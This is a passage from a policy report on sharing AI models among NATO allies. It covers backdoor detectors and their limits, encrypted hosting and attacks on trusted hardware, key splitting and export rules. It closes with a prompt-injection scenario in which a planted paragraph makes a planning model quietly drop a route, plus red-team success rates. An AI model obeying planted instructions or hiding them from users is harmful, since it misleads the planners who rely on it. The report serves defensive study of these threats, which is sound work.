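The other family of detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger from its effect. For an image classifier, the detector starts with a patch of arbitrary pixels, measures how it shifts the model's answer, and adjusts it repeatedly until the model assigns almost any picture containing the patch to one category. If a small patch can do that, it is probably a trigger. The tester can then try the patch on the real system, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

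Text is harder to search than images because a program cannot adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel. BERT, an early language model, has 30,522 tokens, so there are about 28 trillion possible three-token phrases. Some detectors avoid this problem by starting with a blend of every token and gradually forcing the blend towards a single token.

A team led by Purdue University built BAIT, a detector for large language models that searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It assumes that a triggered model always produces the same text, such as a propaganda slogan. Training on that slogan strongly links each word to the next. If the tester adds its first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the slogan, whatever the prompt was about. BAIT therefore tries every token as a possible first word and looks for continuations that stay likely across many unrelated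 prompts. This means testing tens of thousands of starting points rather than trillions. On 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods that the team had adapted.

Each row of the table covers one TrojAI round. The weight-analysis scores come from one team, and the trigger-reconstruction scores are the best that Reese and colleagues report for that round, including BAIT's for language models. In earlier rounds, trigger reconstruction reached 0.96 for models that find objects in images and 0.92 for models that answer questions.

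| Model's task | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering a simulated agent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | No result given |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| General text (large language models) | No result given | 1.00 |

Reconstruction can be slow. TrojAI allowed ten minutes to scan each model that finds objects in images, but several existing scanners needed about 50 hours. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of the image.

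### Where the detectors failed

The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks. Reese and colleagues list only 12 models in that round's secret test set and no holdout. If half of the 12 had backdoors, as in the programme as a whole, a detector that caught all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the test, so it had not simply learned the original test set. But the test covered only models with about seven billion weights and backdoors that paired fixed phrases with fixed answers.

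The bridge backdoor has no fixed answer, so BAIT would have no repeated sentence to find. The backdoor might change 50 tonnes to 62 for one bridge and 40 to 55 for another. In large models, a trigger can also be a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete against such attacks, and call the security of large language models a crisis.

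Detectors also struggled with less reliable backdoors. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 models whose backdoors fell below that threshold. Results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions, the same kind of change typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. An enemy with thousands of chances a day may be content with a backdoor that works half the time, so a standard should also require tests against less reliable backdoors.

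Many detectors worked only on the kind of model their developers had prepared for. Some that did well in one image round failed in the next, and changes in how the testers had trained the models could make detectors less accurate. The best remedy was to combine detectors from several teams. These combinations beat those from a single team, although their results on holdout models were uneven. Allies therefore have an advantage if their national laboratories develop detectors separately.

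### What an alarm means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector catches 90. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct.

B should therefore investigate an alarm before accusing a supplier. If a second detector with the same error rates agrees, the probability of a backdoor rises to about 89%, provided that the two make mistakes independently. They may not, because models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and both detectors may react to the same one. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and found that they caused persistent false alarms. B may still want to fix such a flaw, because an enemy who discovered it could use it like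 a planted trigger.

The answer also depends on how common backdoors are. The TrojAI teams tried their methods on models in public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, so one in 1,000 may be too high for an ordinary download. An allied planning model is a far more attractive target. If B thought the chance of a backdoor was one in ten before testing, there would be about a 91% chance that a single alarm was correct, and a clean result would still leave about a one in 90 chance of a backdoor. A standard should require assessors to state the probability they assumed before testing, because otherwise two nations could interpret the same result very differently.

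Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate it removed by the share of the model's normal performance it kept. A repair that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers the model's general test score from 60 to 57 scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The best repair of image models scored above 0.9. In the language-model results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the top score was 0.52, while the example program NIST gave teams to help them prepare their entries scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. B would usually do better to return to a version that predates the problem.

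### The theoretical limit

Better detectors will not catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that some backdoors can evade any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Their two main results both concern classifiers, and each depends on an unproven but widely accepted cryptographic assumption.

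The first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, and that digital signatures exist that nobody can efficiently forge. The attacker adds a hidden component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, made with the attacker's private key. If it is, the model changes its answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, so even one who had the clean model for comparison could not efficiently find an input on which the two disagreed. But someone who could inspect the model's internal structure might notice the signature checker, which is a good reason for B to insist on receiving the files.

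The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower case. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the training program draws many random features and learns only how to combine them. The attacker secretly controls the random draw. No efficient tester can detect the backdoor if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. A similar result holds for a simple network with one layer of random units, assuming that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

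If their assumptions hold, the two results rule out a general method that is both efficient and certain to find every backdoor, though neither shows that ordinary poisoning of a large language model produces an undetectable one. An approval certificate should therefore list the tests a model passed and the triggers they covered, and never describe the model as free of backdoors.

### A test plan for the host

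B can still make an attack much harder by combining tests with different weaknesses.

| Test | What B does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Compares the network's design with the supplier's description | Backdoors in the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | Screens it, then trains a trial model on the full mixture | Effects that appear only in the larger model |
| Typical questions | Tests the exact version that staff will use | Triggers that are not in the questions |
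| Substitution | Changes one detail of a question at a time | Triggers outside the list, or in combination |
| Weights | Compares the fine-tuned version with A's original | Backdoors already in the original |
| Reconstruction | Runs detectors from at least two unrelated teams | Weak backdoors and varied answers |

Substitution tests suit military models particularly well, because planners know which details should not affect an answer. B can describe a bridge's construction in full, ask the model what load the bridge can bear, and repeat the question with only the river's name changed. The answer should stay the same. Testing 5,000 river names with 20 versions of the question would take 100,000 requests. At 500 tokens each, that is 50 million tokens, or about 0.5% of the tokens exchanged in a day between NATO's cyber work and one provider.

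Testing combinations takes much more computation. If the backdoor appears only when a request names two particular rivers, there are about 12.5 million pairs to try. With 20 versions of the question for each pair, the test would use 125 billion tokens and take more than 12 days at that rate. B could test every name on its own, then concentrate on combinations an enemy would be likely to choose, such as a river and the unit due to cross it.

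B also needs to know whether its detectors work on its own model, which may be far larger than any model in TrojAI. It can plant a harmless backdoor in an isolated copy, give the copy to its testers without telling them the trigger, and see whether they find the backdoor. Twenty such trials with different triggers would measure the detectors better than their published scores do. If the testers found 12 of the 20, B could report a rough detection rate of 60% for that kind of backdoor alongside the result.

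A backdoor is far easier to detect when its trigger is known. The TrojAI testers trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of models with known triggers, and half of these classifiers scored 0.993 or better at recognising when the backdoor was active. They did best when the planted answer came immediately after the trigger (0.998 on average) and less well when it could come later (0.865). If an ally discovers a real trigger, B could build such a classifier to check requests while preparing a replacement model.

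The plan applies to updates as well as first deliveries, though B can adjust the amount of testing. A new add-on for formatting reports might need only the first three tests and a weight comparison. A new base model for planning river crossings needs all six. Some backdoors will pass every test, so comparing several models' answers while they are in use adds protection.

### What allies could pool

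Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to attack models before they enter service. Smaller NATO members would struggle to afford such a team alone, but they could share what it needs most.

Reference models are the easiest thing for allies to share. Detectors that analyse weights need examples of clean and backdoored models, and testers need models with known backdoors to measure how well any detector works. Each nation could contribute models with backdoors built with its own methods, in its own language and around military subjects. TrojAI released its practice models publicly, which gives allies a starting point. A backdoored model is dangerous if someone mistakes it for a working version, so the allied register should list the hashes of all such models as permanently refused.

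Detectors are more valuable when they come from different teams, but B will not want to send foreign laboratories a model trained on secret orders. TrojAI's arrangement avoids this by bringing the detector to the models. C could send B its detector in a sealed software package, and B would run it on a machine without a network connection and return only the score. B should check that the output is a single number, since a hostile detector could hide pieces of the model's weights in a longer report. C may want an inspector present to confirm that B ran the detector on the right model.

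**Secret test sets** are the hardest to share safely. A supplier who obtained the questions could train its model to answer them well without improving it in general. An enemy who learned which rivers the substitution tests named could do something worse, by choosing a river they left out for its backdoor.

The answers to a secret test can leak through teams' scores, even if nobody steals them. With a set of 12 models, a team could change its verdict on one model at a time and see whether its accuracy rose or fell. After a first submission, 12 more would reveal which models had backdoors, which would take six days at one submission every 12 hours. TrojAI's testers compared several teams' scores on the secret set and the holdout in one image round and found no sign of this, but the language-model rounds had no holdout to compare.

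Allies could reduce the danger by having each nation keep its own set of test questions, show it to nobody else, and run it on a sealed machine at the host. If twelve nations did this, a leak from one would expose a twelfth of the questions. The host and the supplier would see only whether the model passed or failed, and the number of attempts would be limited. Each nation would retire its questions after a few uses and could then add them to the public practice set.

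Testers should also keep checking whether their questions have leaked. If a model answers 95% of 1,000 old questions correctly but only 85% of 1,000 new ones of equal difficulty, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The old questions have probably reached someone who trained the model, and testers should review every approval that has relied on them since the suspected leak.

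## Running one nation's model on another nation's computers

When nation B uses a model owned by nation A, B can search the model's weights for backdoors only if it holds them, but A may be reluctant to hand them over. A could keep the model and let B query it over a network. It could also send B encrypted weights that only approved machines can open, or ordinary weights that B can read. Or the allies could build a model together and each hold a copy.

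### Four hosting arrangements

| | A hosts the model | B holds encrypted weights | B holds readable weights | Allies build one jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could steal the weights | Insiders and intruders at A | The same, plus anyone who defeats the hardware at B | Insiders and intruders at A or B | Insiders and intruders at any partner with a copy |
| Who could alter the model | A, possibly without B noticing | A, through an update that B accepts | A before delivery, B afterwards | Any partner that supplies data or code |
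| Who could read the questions | A | Nobody, if the protection works | B | Whichever partner hosts that copy |
| Who could switch it off | A | A by withholding the key, B by cutting the power | B | Each host, for its own users |
| What happens if the link to A fails | The service stops | The model runs until its next restart | Nothing | Nothing |

C depends on its own link to the host in every case. NVIDIA, which sells the chips for the encrypted option, argues that a remote service protects the supplier, readable weights protect the customer's data, and encrypted weights protect both.

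B cannot inspect encrypted weights, so detectors that analyse them would have to run inside the protected machine. B could also fine-tune the model there, if A approved the training program. B should keep the key to the resulting add-on, or A could read what the model had learned from B's operation orders.

A supplier that hosts the model has the most power over its users. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, note that such a supplier can refuse certain military uses, change the model without warning, or raise the price. They suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic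 by October*, reported that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. A smaller ally would probably find switching suppliers harder.

No outside supplier can withdraw a joint model, but most allies could not afford one. For an important planning model, the best starting point is to run it in the host nation's data centre with its weights encrypted, as long as the host also keeps in reserve a simpler model whose weights it can read.

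### How confidential computing works

Encryption normally protects a file only in storage or in transit. To answer a question, a computer has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where an administrator could copy them. Confidential computing closes that memory to the people who run the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design that would work like this in the three-nation case:

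1. A encrypts the weights and sends them to B. The key stays in a key service, a guarded system that decides which machines may have it.
2. B starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within its server. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, and neither B's administrators nor the server's main operating system can read it.
3. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of its software, including the program that will load the model. These hashes are called measurements.
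4. The hardware signs the measurements together with a public key that the machine has just created. This signed statement is the attestation. The AI chip produces one of its own.
5. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the measurements match software A has approved. It then encrypts the weights key with the machine's public key, so that no other machine can open it.
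6. The machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted connection.

If one of B's administrators changed the loading program to copy the weights onto a drive, the program's hash would change in step 3 and the key service would refuse to release the key in step 5.

All three nations need to see the loading program's source code, A to check that the program will not leak the weights, and B and C to check that it will not leak their questions. They can use a reproducible build to confirm that the program was built from that code. The same loader can serve many models, so allies could audit one together and keep using it.

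The measurements normally cover the software but not the weights, so the loader should check the weights against A's signed list of files and add the model's root hash to the attestation. C could then confirm from its own headquarters which version B is running, which it could not do from signed paperwork alone.

C's computers can also encrypt each question so that only the protected machine can read it. This would hide C's plans from B's administrators, but it would also prevent B's security team from searching the questions for signs of model extraction. A search program would have to run inside the protected machine and send out only alerts.

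Where the key service runs matters as much as the encryption. If A keeps it in a commercial cloud account, an intruder who takes over A's administrator account can change the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the service on A's own computers avoids that, but B then needs a working link to A at every restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two security levels as requiring the key service to run inside the protected machine. This is difficult to build because some protected machines have no permanent storage.

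Another suggestion is to keep the key service offline except when a machine has to load a particularly risky model. That would suit a data centre that restarts its servers once a month, but not a headquarters with unreliable power.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that the system does not protect against. They include hostile software from the model's supplier, flaws in the program that runs the model, an application that records users' questions, and a dishonest key-service administrator. They also include physical attacks and side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that leak from a working computer. B can still delete the machine or disconnect it.

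### Chip support and the cost in speed

NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 chips support confidential computing when paired with Intel or AMD processors. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the one-terabyte model in the example would need at least six of them. The connections between those chips also need encryption, which the B200 supports. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin platform extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 chips.

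Google already offers its Gemini models in this way. Sambi (2026) says they can run on Google's disconnected cloud, which NATO chose for its training centre. NVIDIA says confidential computing on its chips protects both Google's model and the customer's questions and fine-tuning data. It is unclear whether NATO uses confidential computing on its cloud.

Estimates of the speed penalty vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in a low figure.

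| Test | Chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches |
| Wang and colleagues, 7-billion-weight model | One H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30-billion-weight model | One H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
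| Asad and Grunseid, training a model | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The figures for Wang and colleagues are percentages of normal speed. Their abstract gives 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided by the slower speed in confidential mode. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic on the chip. The delay comes from moving data and commands across encrypted connections. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, the processor sent the chip about 181 separate commands for each step of an answer, and each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

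Configuration therefore matters more to B's budget than the encryption itself. A 3% loss would require about 3% more servers for the same work, and a 35% loss about 54% more. B should measure the loss on its own model before buying, with as many simultaneous users as it expects in a crisis. In the H100 tests, the larger model reached its limit at around 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and around 40 without it.

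### Attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack on the processors that confidential computing relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory chips and records the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers built it from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 in earlier work. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

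The researchers used the device to recover secret keys without breaking the encryption directly. In these processors, the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted, and the researchers worked out the keys from that repetition. One was the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign attestations. With it, they could pass off an unprotected computer as a trusted one, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected machine on an AMD processor.

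Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products are not meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change the memory encryption in current processors. AMD planned no fix either, according to The Hacker News (2025), which reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers who developed one of them thought it could be carried out by dishonest cloud staff, data centre technicians or police, or by someone who tampered with memory chips during manufacture or shipping.

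Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from the way protected software used memory. The attack did not require physical access to the machine. Intel says programmers can prevent it by following its guidance on side channels, so a standard should require the program that loads the model to follow that guidance.

These attacks undermine one of the main reasons for sending encrypted weights, which is that A would not have to trust B. B owns the building and could attach such a device at any time. Encryption still protects against a remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator, but A needs an agreement and inspections to protect itself from B's government. RAND's recommendations for the top two security levels call for hardware with protection against physical attack. Processor makers say their current products do not provide enough,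 so guards, sealed cases and cameras are also needed.

### Equipment that an enemy can capture

A data centre can keep strangers away from its servers, but a headquarters near the front may have to abandon a server. The enemy could then take it to a laboratory and work on it for months.

Losing a captured server's attestation key may be worse than losing its weights, because the enemy could use the attestation key to pose as an approved machine and ask the key service for the key to a larger model. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. For allies, the list should also state which model each processor may load, so that a field server could obtain only the field model's key. The unit would have to report a captured server quickly so that the key service could remove its processors from the list.

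Erasing the decryption key makes the weights already on the server unreadable, but only if no other copy of the key or the readable weights remains nearby. Erasing a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. If the key exists only in memory that loses its contents without power, disconnecting the power erases it. But an ordinary power cut would also leave the unit without a model until the key service sends the key again.

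Some commercial products already work similarly. A vendor quoted in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* says that the machine loses the model when it switches off. It also records any violation of its protection and must then go back to a supplier, according to the vendor. A military may be unable to return equipment in the middle of a campaign, so its version would need a way for two authorised officers to restore the machine on site.

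The allies would lose less if an enemy captured a smaller model. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up four gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Developers can train it on public manuals and unclassified examples, while the unit's secret documents stay in a separate encrypted store. An enemy who captured only the model would learn little about allied plans. However, the smaller model would give worse answers to difficult questions, and B would have to test and register it separately.

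### Splitting the key among five nations

If A alone controls the key, it can stop B from restarting the model in a crisis. If B alone controls the key, A has in effect given B the weights. Allies can avoid both problems by splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it.

The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. To share the secret number 42, a computer chooses two other numbers at random, such as 5 and 3, and forms the equation

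y = 42 + 5x + 3x²

Each nation receives one point on the curve.

| Nation (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

The secret is the value of y when x is 0. Nations 1, 2 and 3 can recover it as 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Real systems use much larger numbers and wrap them around at a fixed prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

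If each nation had an independent 2% chance of losing its share to an enemy in a given year, the chance that at least three nations would lose theirs that year would be about one in 13,000.

The cost in availability depends on how many nations can respond when B needs the key:

| Chance of reaching each nation | One nation holds the key | Any three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 77.4% |
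| 70% | 70% | 83.7% | 16.8% |

A three-of-five split is more reliable than a single key holder in both cases, but in the second it fails about one time in six. These figures assume that nations fail independently, but an attack on a shared satellite link could cut off several at once. Lowering the threshold to two of five would raise availability in the second case to 96.9%, but an enemy would then need only two shares. Even when every link works, B may have to wait for officials in three capitals to approve the request.

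The protected machine should rebuild the key inside its own encrypted memory, because otherwise an administrator could copy it. Splitting the key controls only when a model can start, so a nation that objects to how B is using the model cannot take its share back from a machine that is already running. The standard could require B to restart the model with fresh approval every 30 days, but some approvals would then fall due in the middle of operations.

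### Secret data inside the weights

These controls determine who can open the weights, but not how secret the weights are. An attacker with access to a model may be able to extract passages of its training data, test whether a particular document was in that data, or infer general facts about the collection. In 2023 a team from the defence company Thales recovered confidential training data in a challenge set by France's defence procurement agency, according to the company's position paper *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, by Addad, Blanchette and colleagues. Further training on new data does not reliably remove the risk.

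Even the cautious rule of giving B's fine-tuned model the highest grade of any document used to train it may set the grade too low. Five hundred supply reports might each record one harmless delivery, but a model trained on all of them could reveal where a brigade is assembling. Addad and colleagues recommend assessing a model's sensitivity separately from its data's.

A nation that wants to lower the grade later needs good evidence. Differential privacy adds controlled noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any single document. It usually makes the model less accurate, and it gives much weaker protection to a fact that appears in fifty reports. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a document's influence after training, but the technique is immature. B can also hire testers to try to extract secrets, although their failure would not prove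 that the secrets are gone. It is safer to remove details the model does not need, such as locations and sensor specifications, before training.

These questions became more pressing in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models had been used to read classified documents but not trained on them, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon would own the data, only company staff with clearances could see it, and the first trials would use unclassified material. Training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Vincent reported that by September US officials were describing early deployments of leading models tuned for military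 use. Such tuning need not involve classified data.

If the Pentagon trained a model on intelligence that foreigners may not see, it could not give the weights to B under the cautious rule. The United States would need a separate version for allies, trained only on material it could release to them. American and allied staff might then get different answers to the same question, and allies would have to test their version themselves.

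### Filters, adapters and federated learning

B can keep secret reports out of the weights by leaving them in a document store. Before passing a question to the model, the software looks up the user's clearance and retrieves only reports that person may read. If C withdraws a report, B can delete it without retraining anything. But this filter depends on the reports being tagged accurately, and a user can sometimes piece together a secret from several permitted answers. A filter that checks only the finished answer is much weaker, because a model trained on a secret can output it in words the filter does not recognise.

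Separate adapters suit skills that a model has to learn from secret examples. An adapter is a small add-on like those B already uses for its operation orders. B could train one on reports that all three nations may see and another on its own secrets, and the server would load only those that a user's clearance allows. If the server loaded the wrong one, it could expose B's secrets to C's staff. Each group of nations that shares data could also need its own adapter, and three nations can form seven such groups, while twelve can form 4,095. Allies would have to agree on a few groups, because B has to test and guard every adapter separately.

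Federated learning lets nations train a model together without sending each other their reports. Each nation trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes in its weights to a central server, which averages them. If training raised one weight by 0.2 in nation A's copy and by 0.1 in B's but lowered it by 0.6 in C's, the shared model's weight would fall by 0.1. If the nations trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, each would send about ten gigabytes a round instead of a terabyte.

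The changes can still reveal something about the reports, especially to whoever runs the server. The nations can encrypt the changes so that the operator can read only the average, but this makes poisoning harder to catch. In the example, C alone reversed the direction of the change, and with encryption nobody could see that C was responsible. The finished model also contains traces of every nation's data, so it should carry all of their release restrictions. Federated learning therefore suits data that the partners could in principle share but would rather not copy, and is less suitable for secrets that one of them is not allowed to know.

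### Export rules

Sending weights abroad also needs legal permission. If A is the United States, two sets of rules may apply. The Commerce Department controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for some allies. In May 2025 it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. An exporter would need to check what has replaced it.

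The State Department's arms export rules (ITAR) cover software and technical data connected with weapons. They would not normally apply to a general-purpose model, but they could apply to a version that A has fine-tuned on missile designs. Hosting that version in the United States would not avoid the rules, because giving a foreign officer an answer that contains controlled technical data counts as an export.

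Under ITAR, sending unclassified data abroad does not count as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and meets certain other conditions, but giving a foreign recipient the means to read it does. It is less clear how this applies to a machine at B that decrypts the weights without letting anyone there read them, so A should ask the State Department before its key service releases the key. The encryption rule does not cover classified weights, which have to travel under government security agreements.

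Since 1 September 2024, an exemption from US arms export rules (ITAR) has let approved companies and government bodies in the AUKUS countries (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) exchange many controlled items without individual licences. Technologies on an exclusion list still need licences, and classified transfers must follow the usual security rules.

The exemption does not extend to the rest of NATO. If B were the United Kingdom and C were Poland, B could receive controlled weights under the exemption but would need separate US authorisation to pass them to C. B would also need authorisation if the model's answers to C's staff contained controlled technical data. Addad and colleagues advise partners to work out licences and security agreements before a project starts, taking into account the rules of any third country whose technology is involved. The register of approved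 models should therefore record, for each version, which countries may hold the weights, which may only send questions, and who can authorise a further transfer.

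## Protecting a model in use from hostile inputs

Signatures and attestation cover a model's files and software, but not the documents that reach the model afterwards. An enemy can therefore use prompt injection in those documents to choose the answer that nation B gives nation C's staff, even if nation B runs an approved model on an approved machine.

### How a false report reaches a planner

Suppose an enemy expects allied troops to search an abandoned lorry. The enemy leaves a folder of fuel records in the cab, and one page contains a paragraph addressed to any AI system that reads it.

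1. A's soldiers find the folder and scan it. A uploads the scan to the shared intelligence store as a Secret report that B and C may read.
2. The store's search software cuts the scan into passages and computes a list of numbers that represents each passage's subject. The planted paragraph names several bridges on the northern route, so its numbers are close to those of any question about them.
3. A planner in C asks which bridges can carry a 60-tonne tank. C's planning assistant, which uses B's model, fetches the five closest passages and pastes them in beside the question.
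4. One of the five is the planted paragraph. It instructs the model to leave out the northern route and not to mention the instruction, and the model obeys.
5. The planner receives a tidy list of southern bridges and sends the column south.

Every earlier check passes. The soldiers did find the folder, A did upload it, and the weights match the signed list.

An enemy can also mislead a model without planting instructions, by poisoning its search index. If the enemy plants ten reports that give the same false load limit, they could fill all five places in the search results and displace the true figure. A model that ignores every planted instruction would still repeat the false number.

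A partner's system is a third route for hostile inputs. B's software agent might summarise the folder and send the summary to C's agent. If the summary repeats the instruction, C's agent may be more likely to follow it because it comes from an ally rather than a scanned page.

### How often these attacks work

One large public test was a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each attempt, a participant wrote text to fill a gap in an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the answer the user saw.

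The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An enemy who leaves a folder in a lorry would know much less, unless they had stolen a copy of the model to practise on.

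Newer models resist much better. The table below combines several tests, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Control of a computer through its screen, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
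| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat, the July rows from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September rows from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

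Opus 5's score more than doubled between July and September because Gray Swan changed the set of attacks. An approval certificate should therefore give the date of the attacks as well as the score. The choice of supplier also matters. In the September test, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most others did so 24% to 53% of the time.

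Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. Fable 5.1's failure rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called software tools. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. B should test the model inside its own planning software, because a published score for browser use is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks when it reads from a document store.

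Even a low success rate for planted documents can be too high for a shared store. If each planted document had an independent 0.1% chance of success and the model read 1,000 of them, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. A store that several armies fill with captured papers and web pages could easily take in that many.

### Defences that do not rely on the model

The first defence is to keep instructions apart from data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it. This helps, but it still depends on the model treating the marked text as data. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text away from whatever decides the agent's next step.

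B could do this with two models. A reader model with no tools goes through the documents and fills in a form with each bridge's name, load limit and date. Ordinary software checks that the load limit is a number between, say, 1 and 200, and that the name is on the map. Only the form reaches the planning model. A load limit that passes the check cannot contain an instruction to ignore the northern route, but it can still be false, and the reader model can still leave a bridge out. Software can catch omissions by comparing the completed forms with the map. This design is less flexible, because the planning model cannot ask about anything the form does not cover.

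Militaries should also limit what an AI agent can do. According to Anthropic, any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to hostile inputs. If an assistant can read secret reports but cannot send messages, it cannot follow a planted instruction to copy them to an outside address.

Some actions will need a person's approval. Attackers hide their work, so an officer who approves a message based on the agent's own summary may be reading text that the attacker dictated. Ordinary software should generate the approval screen and show the exact message, its recipients and the documents the agent had read. Staff stop reading such screens if they see hundreds a day, so B should reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse.

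B can use logs to trace an attack afterwards. For each answer, it should record the question, the retrieved passages and their hashes, any tools the agent used and the model version. If B later learns that the folder was planted, it can find all the answers that drew on it and warn the officers who received them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend monitoring inputs and outputs in real time to catch prompt injection and unusual behaviour.

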